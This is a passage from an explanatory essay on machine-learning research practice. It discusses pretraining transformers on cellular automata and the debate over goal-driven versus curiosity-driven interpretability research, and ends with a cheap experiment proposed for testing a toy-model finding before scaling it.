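A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to the states of its neighbours. In this study, the grid had 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and a different small neural network with random weights set the rule for each training sequence. The researchers turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and discarded the most repetitive sequences, those that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size. To predict the next grid, a transformer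 has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it. Memorising helps it little, since each sequence follows a different rule.

After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues replaced the token embeddings and output weights, kept everything else and trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models reached a given level of predictive performance up to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from random weights. Their final perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) was about 4% to 6% lower in the main comparisons. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, almost ten times as much data.

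To find out which weights produced the benefit, the researchers reset one type of component at a time to random values before training on text. Resetting the attention weights removed the most benefit, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to attention. The effect of keeping the MLP weights depended more on how well the two kinds of data matched. Keeping the MLP weights from the automata hurt performance on web text but made almost no difference on code. This is consistent with attention learning general ways to find and combine earlier information, while MLPs store facts about particular data.

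This experiment is the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' addition experiment, which gave a toy model pretrained number embeddings. Both transplant weights, so both give causal evidence that something learned in one setting is useful in another, even if the researcher doesn't know what that something is.

Lee and colleagues suggest induction heads as a candidate. After training on automata, their models had 22 times as many heads that attend like induction heads as randomly initialised models did. But random networks have very few such heads, and the researchers did not switch off these heads in the trained models to see whether the benefit disappeared. Sabry and Belz's results showed that a count of such heads doesn't establish that a model relies on them. The text training also updates every weight, so the circuits learned from automata may not survive it. They could speed up learning at first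 and then be replaced.

The gains on reasoning were smaller. After fine-tuning, accuracy on GSM8K with 32 attempts per problem rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The gain was larger on a set of varied reasoning tasks and not statistically significant on the main programming test. Web text benefited most from the least compressible automaton sequences, and code from more regular ones. No model trained on more than 98 billion tokens of text, less than the budget at which Canon's effect was lost in noise. The advantage here is much easier to see than Canon's, but nobody knows whether it lasts through a trillion tokens. On one collection of web text it grew between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, while on another it was smaller at 3 billion than at 400 million.

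### How researchers decide what to test

Allen-Zhu checked synthetic results against real text, as did Lee and colleagues. Neel Nanda, whose analysis of modular addition is one of the best-known studies of a toy model, has complained that many people never make this check. In an interview about research practice, he described newcomers to AI safety who play with toy models, form elegant hypotheses and write detailed proposals with no step for checking whether real language models work that way. He called this a crucial mistake, because real models are messy.

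In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this complaint into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it. A proxy task is good if success on it would change your mind about whether you had made progress.

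Their main example of doing without one is their own work on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into interpretable parts. For much of 2024, they tried to make these tools reproduce the activations more accurately. They succeeded, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more when they asked whether the tools helped with a specific task, such as building a classifier that still works on unfamiliar data, though the tools mostly didn't help with that one.

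Google DeepMind's policy is to exclude toy models, along with very small language models such as GPT-2-small, from the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that such projects can be great but wants them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. When the aim is understanding, the proxy task can simply be a prediction that might turn out to be false.

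A study can begin with exploration, before the researchers choose a goal or a task, as Venhoff and Arcuschin's study of base and reasoning models did. They compared the two kinds of model token by token and saw that the largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When they gave the base model that word, it could continue reasonably well. They then built the hybrid model described earlier to test what they had noticed.

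In the comments on the post, a reader whom others call Richard objected that choosing projects this way drives people away from the most important discoveries. He thinks these usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team partly agrees with the objection. They want some of the field to do curiosity-driven work, but expect researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

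Bau made a similar case at a workshop in December (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Glassmakers in Murano were already putting lenses to practical use in spectacles when Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text to mention Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun.

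That correction narrows the disagreement. Galileo didn't need to know what astronomy would be used for, but he did have a question on which two accounts of the world differed. We can ask that a toy finding address such a question without demanding a practical use. The dispute is also mainly about which projects to start, and starting one with a toy model takes few resources. Richard's argument is strong against a rule that forbids a small experiment because nobody can name its benefit, but it is a much weaker reason to spend 40,000 processor hours on a finding before anyone has tried to disprove it with fewer resources.

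### Four questions before a large run

None of these authors offers a checklist for toy findings, but their arguments and the two case studies suggest four questions.

A toy finding is more useful to test at scale if it predicts something that a rival account denies. It was fairly safe to predict that Canon would help transformers, because many additions help a little. The claim that a simple linear model with Canon would match Gated DeltaNet was more informative, because it contradicts the idea that Gated DeltaNet's advantage comes from its more elaborate memory.

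A toy result should hold up on more varied data, because Google DeepMind's worry about quirks applies most to a network trained on one narrow puzzle. Allen-Zhu used five tasks and every level of difficulty, and Lee and colleagues used a new rule for each sequence. Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzle, with its four combinations of operations, has not yet met this condition.

Testing on an intermediate model takes less compute than a large training run, but it is useful only if that model can show the effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter runs on 100 billion tokens could not show it for Canon layers, and small pretrained models cannot show it when a method needs skills that only larger models have.

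A test isn't worth running if nobody would give up the finding after a null result. A useful design also includes a condition in which the effect should certainly appear. If it doesn't appear there, the experiment is too weak to detect it.

Wang and colleagues argue that their toy model couldn't join facts it had seen only on their own because training never stored a copy of those facts in the upper layers. The rival explanation, raised earlier for Balesni and colleagues' results, is that the model finds the bridge entity in a form that the later layers can't use. One way to test these explanations is to make layers share their weights, so that every stored fact is available at every depth. This should clearly improve performance if Wang and colleagues are right, as it did in their toy model, but should help little if the rival explanation is right. The test might not separate the two cleanly,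 because sharing weights could also push the layers towards a common form.

The finding hasn't yet been tested on varied data. Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities and the share of joined facts, but every input was three tokens in a fixed order. Repeating the experiment with each fact written in many different sentences would not require a larger network.

If the result survived that, the intermediate test would also take little compute. A researcher could mix invented facts into 10 billion tokens of web text, with some facts appearing only on their own and others also in combinations, and train two models of 300 million parameters, one of them with shared layers. Allen-Zhu estimates that training takes about 5,200 H200 hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens. At that rate, each model would take about 16 H200 hours, although small models may use the hardware less efficiently.

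The facts that appear in combinations are needed to interpret a failure. If both models could use these facts in new two-step questions, but sharing layers did not help with the facts seen alone, that would be evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation for models trained on text. If neither model could combine even the facts practised in combinations, the experiment would not test the explanation, and a larger version might fail in the same way, as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models did on two-step questions from the prompt. The evidence so far justifies testing the finding with the two 16-hour runs, but not yet with a 40,000-hour one.
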